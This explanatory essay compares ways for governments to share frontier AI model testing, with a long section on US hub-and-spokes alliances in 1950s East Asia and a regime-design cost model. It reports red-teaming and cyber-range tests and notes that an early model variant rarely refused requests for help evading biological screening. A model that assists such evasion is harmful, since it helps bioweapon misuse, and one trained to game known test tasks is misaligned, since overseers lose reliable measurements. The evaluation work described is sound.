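# Bilateral agreements or one international body for testing frontier AI models

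## Testing frontier models and three ways to share the work between countries

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes, meaning public bodies that evaluate advanced AI, whatever their official titles. They test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of a government department and has over 100 technical staff, according to its website. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs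 Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). New agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought every major US developer into voluntary testing before release.

Governments need a way to share access, methods and results across borders. Each country can make its own agreement with one central state, the institutes can make agreements among themselves, or states can set up a single international body that tests for all of them. These structures may unify or fragment evaluation standards, which are the shared rules about what to test, how to run and score the tests, and what result counts as dangerous. The effect depends a good deal on which part of the work governments organise this way.

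### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes four techniques. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow picture of a model's abilities. In red-teaming, experts spend time with the model and try to break its safeguards. Human uplift studies compare what people can do with the model and with existing tools such as internet search. In agent evaluations, testers give the model software tools and a goal, and observe how far it gets by itself. The institute could not test every release, so it chose models by their likely risk, estimated from the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

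UK AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 shows how the steps follow one another. It began with pre-deployment access, which lets a tester use a model before its developer releases it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute worked on a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November. The model's cyber safeguards were off, a deliberate choice in tests of ability because a model's refusal to attack a network reveals little about whether it could.

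UK AISI was studying the risk of cyberattack, which has been one of its priorities since 2024, along with chemical and biological misuse. It wanted to know whether a model could find its own way into a reasonably well-defended company network. It tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to attack without human help. The institute spent five months on a range named Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route that the builders had planted. According to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had no such route.

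Scoring was simple in this case because each run either solved the range or did not. Constantin reports that the institute gave GPT-6.2 Astra 12 attempts and all of them succeeded. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute found that the median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

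Other tests allow partial credit. In April 2026 the institute ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. The score therefore depends on the budget as well as the model. UK AISI made the same point in a July briefing to policymakers, which MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises.

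Someone then has to judge how dangerous a score of twelve out of twelve is, which requires a threshold. In this case, OpenAI had set the threshold itself. The top tier of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, is called "Critical", and one criterion for that tier is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. UK AISI concluded that its results supported OpenAI's decision to place the model in that tier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the limits of this conclusion. No security team was watching the network, so the test could not show whether the model would escape detection. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, roughly that of an attacker who already has a foothold.

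OpenAI released the model on 17 November, four days after the institute's test ended, with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help. AISI's public account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), followed on 1 December. A parallel test of the same model shows more clearly what a report before release can achieve. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of biological risks that began with access on 26 October. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November. It found that an early variant of the model, with the separate biological filters turned off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After hearing this, and before the release, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request in the test.

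None of this lets the tester block a model's release. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it was not a regulator, that it did not aim to designate any system as "safe", and that release decisions remained with the developers.

### Why the work crosses borders

A few countries host the companies that build frontier models, but people use the models almost everywhere. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington research centre CSIS, notes that almost all developers of models above the computing threshold at which the European Union imposes extra duties were American. China has the other large group of developers. Governments elsewhere are responsible for banks, hospitals and power networks that a new model might help someone attack, but they usually have no legal power to inspect a foreign company's model before release.

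Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but held it back from the public because it could find and exploit security flaws. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and the institute released findings six days after the announcement. Other governments outside the United States had to rely on what UK AISI and Anthropic chose to publish.

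Institutes can partly get round this problem by testing models whose developers publish the weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Any institute can download such a model and test it without asking. But AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that can test only open models therefore learns roughly what frontier models could do half a year ago, which is useful for preparing defences but too late to influence a release.

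Developers have their own interest in how governments divide the work. Microsoft has agreed to pre-deployment testing with both CAISI and UK AISI, ITPro reports in *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Two testers are manageable, but CSIS judges it inefficient and often prohibitively expensive for a company to have to prove its product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions.

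### The three structures and their links

In a hub-and-spokes structure, one central party, the hub, has a separate agreement with each partner, or spoke, and the partners have few ties to one another. The United States built its alliances in East Asia this way. With *n* parties, including the hub, this structure needs *n* − 1 agreements.

In a network of agreements among institutes, the institutes deal with one another directly, without a central authority. If every pair has its own agreement, the network is a full bilateral mesh. Each of the *n* parties then has *n* − 1 partners, and each agreement has two parties, so the total number of agreements is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Real networks usually leave many pairs without an agreement. They may also add a common forum, like the ten-member institute network that governments founded in 2024, where members can compare methods while each keeps its own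 tests and judgement.

A multilateral body is one organisation that many states set up under common rules to act for all of them. It is based on a single treaty, but every member still has to sign and ratify it.

| Structure | Agreements for *n* parties | For ten parties | New agreements for an eleventh party | Agreements left if the hub, or any one member, leaves the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub and spokes | *n* − 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 if the hub leaves, 8 if a spoke leaves |
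| Full bilateral mesh | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 45 | 10 | 36 |
| Multilateral treaty | 1 | 1 | 0 (the newcomer joins the existing treaty) | 1 |

The number of agreements grows much faster in a mesh than in the other two structures. Twenty parties would need 190 agreements in a mesh, compared with 19 in a hub-and-spokes structure. But a mesh does not depend on any single member, whereas a hub-and-spokes structure loses every agreement if the hub leaves. A treaty would formally remain in force if the country with most of the developers left, but the testing body might have few models left to test.

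Evaluation standards could diverge across as many texts as there are agreements, but they need not. A hub can write the same standard into all nine of its agreements, and a treaty can leave the standard for each member to decide. The agreements also differ in value. If one of the ten parties hosts all the frontier developers, only 9 of the 45 agreements in the mesh involve that country. The other 36 let parties without a frontier developer share methods, staff and results, but cannot give them access to an unreleased model.

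### Four functions that governments can organise separately

This last point suggests that the question "which structure is best?" is too broad. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra alone involved four functions, and more than one party was responsible for them.

The first is access to models, which OpenAI supplied. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three aspects. One is how deeply the tester can reach into the model, from sending questions and reading answers ("black-box" access) to examining and retraining its internal workings ("white-box" access). Another is how much the developer discloses about training, safeguards and its own test results. The third is how much time the tester gets. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research, for instance, had less than a week with Anthropic's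 Claude Sonnet 4.5. Deeper access tends to make a test more accurate, but it also gives testers more that they could leak, so developers have a reason to keep the number of testers small.

The second function is methods, which include the tasks, software and scoring rules. Institutes can share software without any access to models. UK AISI has made Inspect, its program for running evaluations, free for anyone to use, and presented this as a way to coordinate across borders. Tasks are harder to share, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. AISI kept the details of its methodology confidential to prevent such manipulation. Even a purely technical exchange between institutes therefore requires some trust.

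The third function is running the tests, which requires skilled staff, computing power and secure premises. Two institutes can do it together. In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which covers a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to AISI's summary, they found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability. Neither government needed a treaty with third countries to carry out the assessment together.

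The fourth function is judging what a result means. Two governments can agree that a model solved a range in 12 out of 12 runs and still disagree about whether that is acceptable, because their network defences or tolerance for risk differ. CSIS compares shared definitions to a common ruler, which lets countries measure models in the same way while each sets its own limit, as they already do for the safety of cars and aircraft. This works less well for models than for cars, because a country can keep unsafe cars off its roads but cannot easily keep out an attack launched from abroad with a model that another country considered acceptable.

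### What it means for a structure to suit a function

Five criteria matter when matching a structure to a function. The first is comparable results. A score from one institute should mean the same to another, which requires at least similar tasks, budgets and scoring. The second is secure and timely access. The tester should receive the model early enough to affect its release, and neither the model nor the developer's secrets should leak in the process.

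An institute that receives a model in good time can still be slow to test it. UK AISI had four days for its November test, and SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report. A body that had to consult ten governments before each test could not work that fast unless its members had agreed on the procedure beforehand. Tests also become outdated quickly. After models solved Zero Energy on its first use, UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer". An international standard that took two years to negotiate might well require a test that every new model passes.

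The fourth criterion is independence from any one government. A partner that relies on another country's institute is vulnerable if that country changes its policy. *Safer together*, a 2024 essay by the think tank The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that political shifts or diplomatic tension could end cooperation between institutes. The last criterion is breadth of membership, since a model's release also affects countries without an institute.

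The criteria conflict with one another. A broader and more independent body may be slower and have less access to models. *Safer together* shows similar trade-offs in comparing three possible homes for the institute network's secretariat, its administrative office, although a secretariat does much less than a testing body. A permanent office in one country offers continuity, but other members may suspect that the host sets the priorities. An office that rotates among the members spreads influence but loses experience at each handover. Placing it in an organisation such as the United Nations or the OECD would bring in countries that have no institute, but procedures would be slower and it would be harder to get developers to share their models. The importance of speed depends on the function. A slow procedure is a nuisance when members are agreeing on definitions, but it can make a test useless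 when a developer plans to release a model the following week.

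## Why the United States made bilateral alliances in East Asia

The phrase "hub and spokes" comes from the alliances the United States made in East Asia in the 1950s. John Foster Dulles, who negotiated the first of them and later became President Eisenhower's secretary of state, called the allies "spokes on a wheel". Scholars disagree about why these alliances were bilateral. Some think American leaders chose this structure because they could control small allies better one at a time. Others think American leaders wanted a joint pact but the allies' own preferences prevented it. Anyone who takes these alliances as a model for other kinds of cooperation has to decide between the two accounts, because they lead to different predictions about where the structure will appear again.

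### Three treaties and two looser pacts

The United States signed security treaties with Japan in September 1951, with South Korea in October 1953 and with Taiwan, officially the Republic of China, in December 1954. Izumikawa (2020), in *Network Connections and the Emergence of the Hub-and-Spokes Alliance System*, treats these three alliances as the core of the hub-and-spokes system. The three allies had no defence treaties with one another. The United States also signed a bilateral treaty with the Philippines in 1951.

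In Europe, by contrast, the United States had signed the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, in which it, Canada and ten European countries agreed that an attack on one would count as an attack on all. The members then built an organisation, NATO, with a joint command.

American officials explored a wider Pacific pact before they signed the bilateral treaties. The State Department's internal history of the attempt, *References in the Negotiation of the ANZUS Treaty To Broader Security Arrangements* (1952), records that Dulles set out for Asia in January 1951 with instructions to discuss a pact among the island nations: the United States, Japan, the Philippines, Australia, New Zealand and perhaps Indonesia. Each member would have declared that an armed attack on any of them in the Pacific endangered its own safety and that it would act to meet the common danger. The pact was also meant to protect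 the members from one another, above all from Japan if it became aggressive again.

Britain objected because the plan left it out, and Australia and New Zealand wanted a "white" pact. Dulles ended up negotiating ANZUS, a treaty among Australia, New Zealand and the United States. An early draft gave the treaty's council subsidiary bodies and a role in coordinating military planning. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff objected, so Dulles negotiated the removal of these provisions. He noted afterwards that the council was now a purely political body.

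The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO), formed in 1954, was multilateral, but its members made weaker commitments than NATO's. *Why is There No NATO in Asia?* (Hemmer and Katzenstein, 2002) compares the two treaties. SEATO's members described an attack on one of them only as a threat to peace and safety. They had no unified command or assigned forces, and each government carried out any action itself. In 1962 the United States told Thailand that its commitment did not depend on the other members' agreement. State Department officials had tried to avoid the name SEATO because it invited comparison with NATO. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were not members of SEATO.

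### Control as the motive

Victor Cha, a political scientist at Georgetown University, explains the bilateral treaties as "powerplay". *Powerplay* (Cha 2009) defines this as building an unequal alliance to gain the greatest possible control over the smaller ally's actions. Cha expanded the argument into a book and went through it step by step in a 2016 talk, published as Cha and Myers, *Powerplay*.

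The argument starts from entrapment, the danger that a small ally will drag its protector into a war. Syngman Rhee in South Korea and Chiang Kai-shek in Taiwan were firm anti-communists, which made them the kind of partner Washington wanted. But neither had given up on his civil war. Rhee talked openly of marching north to reunify Korea, and Chiang planned to retake mainland China.

A protector can normally deal with such an ally by keeping its distance. Cha's second premise is that the United States could not do this after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. American leaders had come to believe in the domino theory, which held that if one small country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. They would therefore have to rescue Rhee or Chiang even if he had started the war himself.

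American officials could neither trust their East Asian allies nor abandon them, so they tried to control them. They sought to make each ally dependent on American money, weapons and political support, and then to adjust the supply according to its behaviour. For example, Cha found in the archives that Eisenhower held back a shipment of aircraft until Chiang promised to stop funding guerrillas who raided China from Burma.

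This argument explains why the alliances were bilateral only if control works better one to one than in a shared forum. FPRI's *Doubling Down on Asia* (2018) quotes Cha's view that a multilateral arrangement would have diluted American influence by "putting decisions to committees rather than by fiat". In a joint organisation, the small allies could have supported one another or delayed a decision that the United States would otherwise have made alone. Cha concludes that American leaders preferred to keep the allies separate, citing their lack of enthusiasm when Rhee, Chiang and President Quirino of the Philippines each proposed some form of Asian NATO.

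Japan fits the argument less well, as Cha acknowledges, because no Japanese leader was trying to reconquer territory. The United States wanted control there because Japan was the only great power in Asia, and American planners wanted to secure it for their side while they rebuilt it.

### Rhee and Chiang

In the spring of 1953, as negotiators in Korea neared an armistice, South Korean President Syngman Rhee demanded a defence treaty in return for his cooperation. Eisenhower refused on 22 May. On 18 June Rhee ordered the release of 27,000 North Korean prisoners of war, whose return the communist side had demanded in the talks. American officials feared that he would next withdraw his troops from the United Nations command and attack the North alone. They considered arranging a coup against him, but in July they offered him a treaty instead.

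Cha treats the release of the prisoners as sabotage by an ally who did not want the war to end, while Izumikawa sees it as pressure for a treaty. Han Pyo-wook, a South Korean diplomat of the time, recalled that Rhee thought the armistice was inevitable and wanted the alliance signed first. Izumikawa admits that there is no direct evidence of Rhee's motive, and Rhee may have had both aims. But the American documents favour Izumikawa's view that the push for the alliance came from South Korea. In NSC 157/1, a policy paper of July 1953, American officials still preferred a unified, neutral Korea without American troops to a divided Korea with the South as an ally.

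Although Rhee had forced the United States into the treaty, its terms gave the United States a means of restraining him, as Cha would expect. The United States promised to defend South Korea only if someone attacked it, and South Korea accepted continued American operational control over its armed forces.

Chiang's government asked for a treaty in March 1953 and again in June 1954, but American officials put it off both times. In September 1954, Chinese forces began shelling Nationalist-held islands near the mainland. The United States signed the treaty in December, partly to deter an attack on Taiwan and partly to get Chiang's help in calming the crisis. NSC 5429/3, a draft policy paper by the National Security Council, had already made the treaty conditional on safeguards against any Nationalist offensive to which the United States had not agreed. Chiang promised to consult Washington before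 any large-scale action against the mainland.

Dependence on a bilateral alliance with the United States may have kept Chiang from invading the mainland, but it did not let the Americans decide where he stationed his troops. When they asked him to withdraw from two of the islands, Quemoy and Matsu, he refused, and he later sent more troops there.

### Entrapment of the hub and quarrels between the spokes

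A hub may keep its partners apart to avoid being dragged into a partner's conflict, or to stop the partners from quarrelling with each other. Cha's argument supports only the first reason, but people who cite the East Asian alliances sometimes treat the two as one.

The close relationship between Rhee and Chiang was a problem for the United States. According to FPRI, they tried to work together and make joint use of their ties with the United States. When Rhee visited Taipei in November 1953, he and Chiang agreed that South Korean forces would advance into the North if Taiwan attacked the mainland. A shared organisation could have helped them plan this and press the United States to join in.

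The real quarrel was between South Korea and Japan, which had ruled Korea as a colony until 1945, and American officials tried to reconcile them. Eisenhower asked Rhee in July 1954 to normalise relations with Japan. Rhee refused so firmly that Eisenhower lost his temper, and South Korea and Japan did not normalise relations until 1965. Cha says in the Cha and Myers talk that Japan had no real incentive to reconcile with its neighbours, because it got everything it wanted from the United States. On this evidence, separate ties made it easy for the quarrel to continue and did nothing to settle it. Neither Cha nor Izumikawa argues that Washington separated the two countries to keep the peace between them.

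### Identity, norms and memories of Japanese rule

Other scholars doubt that a wish for control explains why the United States formed different kinds of alliances in Asia and Europe. Hemmer and Katzenstein point out that any great power would like to keep its freedom of action, yet the United States gave some of it up in NATO. The nature of the threat does not explain the difference either. The Korean War began with a conventional invasion in Asia, but it led the allies to strengthen NATO and produced no comparable organisation in Asia.

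Hemmer and Katzenstein's own explanation is collective identity. American policymakers saw Europeans as roughly equal members of a shared community, and Asians as alien and in some ways inferior. A multilateral institution gives weaker members more influence than they would have alone, so a great power will accept one more readily among partners it trusts. Hemmer and Katzenstein draw on social identity theory, a body of psychological research. In experiments, people dividing gains among members of their own group tend to care about the total, but with outsiders they care more about coming out ahead. They do not treat identity as the only cause, and they concede that the evidence on where American attitudes came from is rather sketchy.

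Cha, like Hemmer and Katzenstein, attributes the decision to the United States. Acharya (2005), in *Why Is There No NATO in Asia?*, argues instead that Asian governments developed a norm against collective defence. Many of them had only recently escaped colonial rule. They valued non-interference and suspected that a joint pact led by Western powers would be a new form of control. This may help explain why so few Asian states joined SEATO. But, as Izumikawa objects, it doesn't explain the behaviour of the three main allies well, since South Korea let a foreign power command its army and Japan accepted foreign bases on its territory.

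John Duffield, another political scientist, stresses memories of Japanese aggression, which made other countries reluctant to enter a pact that included Japan. Australia and South Korea did object for this reason. But Chiang's government still wanted Japan included, even though it had fought Japan for years on Chinese soil. Hemmer and Katzenstein add that Germany was at least as much of a pariah after 1945, and that the United States pushed its European allies to accept Germany much harder than it pushed its Asian allies to accept Japan.

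### Izumikawa's model

Izumikawa's main objection is that Cha, like Hemmer and Katzenstein, assumes that the United States wanted bilateral alliances. He argues that it preferred a multilateral pact, and that the hub-and-spokes system was an unintended result of bargaining among four governments.

His model comes from social exchange theory, a branch of sociology that treats relationships as exchanges of things people need. Allies exchange security: promises of defence, weapons, bases and influence over other allies. Izumikawa imagines four states, A, B, C and D, that face a common threat to different degrees. A has by far the most to offer, B has the second most, and C and D have less. A stands for the United States, B for Japan, and C and D for South Korea and Taiwan. He derives five hypotheses:

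1. **Spoke's preference.** B, C and D each want a tie with A more than ties with one another, and they want it more than A does.
2. **Hub's preference.** A gives priority to B, which can offer it the most in return.
3. **Hub-spoke negative connection.** The more A gets from B, the less it needs C and D. If B disappoints, A turns to them.
4. **Coercive binding.** C and D have little to offer A, so they may use threats to obtain its protection. They have little to lose if the threats fail.
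5. **Inter-spoke negative connection.** The more protection a spoke gets from A, the less it wants ties with the other spokes.

A negative connection means that strengthening one tie weakens the motive for another. The fifth hypothesis does most of the work, and although Izumikawa states it in words, it can be written in one line. Let *a* be the security that a spoke gets from the hub, *s* what another spoke could add, *c* the cost of helping that spoke in return, and *u* the value that the first spoke places on security. A tie between the spokes is worthwhile only if

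*u*(*a* + *s*) − *u*(*a*) > *c*.

Each extra unit of security is worth less than the one before, so the left side shrinks as *a* grows. Suppose the tie's drawbacks for South Korea amount to 3. Without an American guarantee, Taiwan's help might be worth 5, making the tie worthwhile. With the guarantee, the same help might add only 1, which is too little to justify the tie. An insecure spoke also has reason to approach the others because a joint front gives it more bargaining power when it asks the hub for more.

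In the model, the hub supports ties among the spokes if they add to its own security and opposes them if they reduce it. The spokes can stay apart without the hub forbidding such ties, and even when it would like them to come together.

Japan is the clearest case. In May 1950 Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida secretly let the Americans know that Japan would host their bases after the occupation, and in February 1951 Japanese diplomats presented their own draft of a bilateral treaty. When an American delegate asked whether Japan would contribute to a regional pact, the Japanese diplomats dismissed the idea. The treaty did not clearly state that the United States had to defend Japan, but Japanese officials knew how much the Americans valued their country and felt safe enough. American protection of South Korea also gave Japan less reason to help that country. Yoshida later explained that Japan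 was secure without reconciling with South Korea because United Nations forces were stationed there.

Taiwan had the weakest guarantee and was the most eager for a pact. It offered South Korea a defence treaty in October 1953, but Rhee had just signed one with the United States and turned the offer down. Chiang also tried to mediate between Rhee and Japan. When members of the new Kennedy administration hinted in 1961 at better relations with China, Taiwan responded with a series of proposals for a regional organisation under American leadership. This change over time is stronger evidence than the contrast among the countries, since Taiwan's history and its memories of Japan had not changed.

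South Korea lay somewhere in between. Its officials feared that closer ties with Japan would encourage the United States to hand over responsibility for Korea and leave. President Park Chung-hee raised this worry with Kennedy in February 1962, even as he moved towards normal relations with Japan.

Izumikawa also finds support for the third hypothesis. By 1954 South Korea had 650,000 troops, while Japan said it would raise no more than 180,000. American planners who had once seen little strategic value in South Korea and Taiwan began to count on their armies, and the bilateral ties with both grew stronger.

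He summarizes the four governments' preferences by ranking three possible systems. A defensive pact would have protected its members, while an offensive one would have helped South Korea and Taiwan reverse the results of their civil wars.

| Government | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defensive pact | Hub and spokes | Offensive pact |
| Japan | Hub and spokes | Defensive pact | Offensive pact |
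| South Korea | Offensive pact | Hub and spokes | Defensive pact |
| Taiwan | Offensive pact | Defensive pact | Hub and spokes |

Of the four governments, only Japan most wanted a hub-and-spokes system, in which each ally had a separate treaty with the United States. The alternatives were a defensive or an offensive multilateral pact, and either would have needed the consent of every member. Japan and South Korea preferred separate treaties to a defensive pact, and the United States and Japan preferred them to an offensive one, so the existing bilateral treaties stayed in place.

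The model's fit with East Asia is weak evidence for it as a general theory, because Izumikawa chose its assumptions to resemble East Asia in the 1950s. He describes the study as partly a "plausibility probe", a first check on whether the approach is worth using elsewhere. There is also little evidence for coercive binding outside South Korea, because the shelling of the islands led to Taiwan's treaty before Taiwan needed to threaten anyone.

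### What the archives show about American wishes

Izumikawa's argument against Cha depends on what American officials wanted. As evidence, he cites three papers of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. The papers have different dates, and some support his argument more strongly than others.

James Lay, the council's executive secretary, circulated the first, NSC 125/2, in August 1952 (Lay, 1952, *United States Objectives and Courses of Action With Respect to Japan*). It commits the United States to encouraging collective security arrangements that include Japan, but "as a long term policy" and with American participation only "where desirable". South Korea and Taiwan did not yet have treaties with the United States. Officials had disagreed about American participation, and the final wording looks like a compromise. Young (1952), in *Informal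 Defense Comments on State Department Draft of NSC Policy Paper*, reported that Defense Department staff wanted to delete any reference to it. Young, who ran the State Department's office for Northeast Asia, replied that no effective Pacific arrangement was conceivable without American participation.

The second paper, NSC 5416, dates from April 1954, after the South Korean treaty and almost eight months before Taiwan's. Izumikawa quotes the Joint Chiefs' complaint that the United States had done too little to develop the allies' collective strength. The Chiefs wanted a regional pact, with a rearmed Japan as its most important part, to stop the demands on American resources from growing.

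Only the third, NSC 5429/5 (Lay, 1954, *Current U.S. Policy Toward The Far East*), came after all three treaties. Eisenhower approved it on 22 December 1954, twenty days after the signing with Taiwan. In it, the National Security Council calls for a Western Pacific pact of the Philippines, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, which the United States would help to form "as soon as possible" and then join. In an earlier version, NSC 5429/2, the council had asked only that the United States be prepared to participate. American interest in a pact therefore grew firmer as the set of bilateral treaties neared completion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials wanted to keep the allies apart.

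The same paper, Lay's NSC 5429/5, also supports Cha. It calls for safeguards against offensives by South Korea and the Nationalists, and for officials to restrain the Nationalists from attacking China. The council evidently saw no contradiction between restraining each ally through its own treaty and bringing the allies together in a pact. It recognized, though, that deep national antagonisms and conflicting interests among the non-communist countries hampered any effort to combine their resources.

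Officials can state an aim in a policy paper without doing much to pursue it. Cha has some good evidence of this from 1951, when he thinks the Pacific pact was "window dressing" for winning Japan as an ally. According to the State Department history, Dulles told the British ambassador in Tokyo that the United States was considering the pact only because of the difficulty over the Japanese peace treaty. He said the Americans would drop the pact at once if Britain could persuade Australia and New Zealand to accept that treaty. The Joint Chiefs' changes to ANZUS and the looseness of SEATO also suggest that American commitment to such aims was weak.

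By the mid-1950s American officials were also taking practical steps towards regional defence. They pressed Rhee to deal with Japan, and in March 1954 they made an aid agreement with Japan that they hoped would speed up its rearmament. In July 1955 the Japanese foreign minister proposed a revised treaty under which Japan would help to defend areas such as Guam, and the Americans welcomed it as a first step towards regional defence. They lost interest after learning that the treaty would not cover the areas around Korea or Taiwan and concluding that Japan mainly wanted American troops to leave. In September 1959 the council set a more modest goal of wider understandings among the allies.

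The two sides are partly talking about different things. Members of a pact can share burdens, by each contributing troops, or decisions, by each having a say over what the others do. The American papers of 1954 are mostly about burdens. Eisenhower wanted to limit military spending, and Asian armies were cheaper than American ones. There is much less evidence that he wanted Rhee and Chiang to have a say in American decisions about war. Cha is therefore persuasive on why the treaties with South Korea and Taiwan contain such tight restraints. But his claim that the United States preferred to keep its allies separate does not hold for the years after 1953, and Izumikawa better explains why they remained separate. Cha himself remarks that the countries of the region had no incentive to engage with each other because they got what they wanted from the United States, which is close to a statement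 of the negative connection.

### Ties among the spokes today

If the negative connection holds, the allies should draw closer to each other when they lose confidence in the United States. The United States ended its treaty with Taiwan in 1980, after recognising the government in Beijing, but its other alliances survived and the allies have gradually built ties with each other. In 2016 Cha described a shift from pairs of countries to groups of three or four, such as the United States with Japan and Australia, or with Japan and South Korea. Izumikawa argues that Japan has become more willing to cooperate because of fears about the relative decline of American power. In 2014 the Japanese government reinterpreted the constitution to let it use force in support of American operations even when Japan was not under attack, and it has since strengthened its ties with Australia and several Southeast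 Asian countries.

South Korea and Japan have found it harder. In 2019 South Korea announced that it would end its military intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan, and did not reverse the decision until that November. At Camp David in August 2023 the two countries and the United States promised to consult one another about common threats. Japan and the Philippines signed an agreement in 2024 that makes it easier for each to send forces to the other's territory, and it took effect in September 2025. Shigeru Ishiba called for an Asian version of NATO in 2024, shortly before he became Japan's prime minister. The agreements that America's allies in the region have made with one another cover consultation, intelligence, training and visits, but contain no promise of mutual defence like NATO's.

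### Conditions for applying the analogy elsewhere

A new case, such as cooperation on testing AI models, resembles the East Asian one only as far as it meets the conditions on which the two explanations rest:

1. **A dominant supplier.** One party has far more of what the others need than they could give one another.
2. **Unequal need.** Each partner needs the hub more than the hub needs that partner.
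3. **Substitution.** What a partner gets from the hub reduces the value of what it could get from the other partners, and ties with them are costly.
4. **Risk of entrapment.** A partner acting on its own could impose serious costs on the hub.
5. **No easy exit.** The hub cannot avoid those costs by leaving the partner to its fate.
6. **Separate leverage.** The hub can increase or reduce what it gives each partner, and a shared forum would weaken this power.

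Izumikawa's explanation requires the first three conditions, and Cha's depends most on the last three. A case may meet only one of these sets. For instance, if there is a dominant supplier but no risk of entrapment, a hub-and-spokes structure may still emerge, but the hub lacks the reason Cha gives for defending it against a joint body.

Whether the hub's and the partners' contributions substitute for each other needs the closest check. Two guarantees against the same invader largely duplicate each other, so an American promise to defend South Korea made a Taiwanese one less valuable to it. Other goods become more useful when partners combine them. A telephone line to one country, for example, loses no value when its owner also has a line to another. Where the hub's and the partners' contributions complement each other in this way, a stronger tie to the hub gives the partners more reason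 to deal with one another, and the East Asian pattern would probably not last.

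## The cost of many agreements against the cost of one

Cha and Izumikawa explain the American alliances by what governments wanted from one another. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* (Thompson and Verdier, 2014) takes an economic approach and models what each structure costs the government that sets it up. It deals with regimes, the rules and agreements by which states cooperate in a field such as trade. In the model, a founder, either one state or a small group acting as one, tries to persuade other states to join. The founder can offer them all the same agreement or write a separate one for each, and the two options are wasteful in different ways.

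### One price for everyone, or a contract for each

Joining a regime burdens some states more than others. A uniform offer has to be generous enough for the most reluctant state that the founder wants to include, so every other member gets more than it needed to join. Thompson and Verdier call this excess the member surplus. Similarly, a baker who would have sold a loaf for two dollars gets three if that is the going price.

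With separate agreements, the founder can pay each state just enough to join, but it has to draft, negotiate and safeguard every agreement. These transaction costs continue after the signing, because someone has to monitor the parties, settle disputes and renegotiate terms.

The model shows what makes the member surplus large. Each of *N* states carries on some activity, such as burning coal, that benefits it and harms the others. Let *a* be the scale of a state's benefit, *c* its own cost per unit of the activity, and *e* the harm that each unit does to each other state. Left alone, a state chooses the level (*a*/2*c*)². The best level for all the states together is lower, because each unit also does *e*(*N* − 1) of harm to the others. If the founder pays a state that amount for every unit it gives up, the total payment is

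*e*(*N* − 1) × (*a*²/4) × [1/*c*² − 1/(*c* + *e*(*N* − 1))²].

The payment rises with the square of *a*, so a state that benefits twice as much from the activity needs four times the payment. A few states can therefore be very expensive to include. If the activity does no harm abroad, *e* is zero and so is the payment. The surplus is large only when the states' costs of joining differ widely and the activity does considerable harm to others.

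When both the surplus and the cost of an agreement matter, the founder does best by dividing the states into three groups. States with low costs join a common treaty on its standard terms. States with higher costs join the treaty and also get a bilateral deal. The founder leaves out states that would cost more than their membership is worth.

Thompson and Verdier illustrate the model with four regimes:

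| Regime | Transaction costs | Member surplus | What states built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment | Low | High | More than 2,700 bilateral treaties |
| Human rights | High | Low | Broad multilateral treaties, most with over 100 ratifications |
| Climate | High | High | Multilateral treaties with different obligations for different countries |
| Trade | High | High | A multilateral core with many bilateral and regional agreements |

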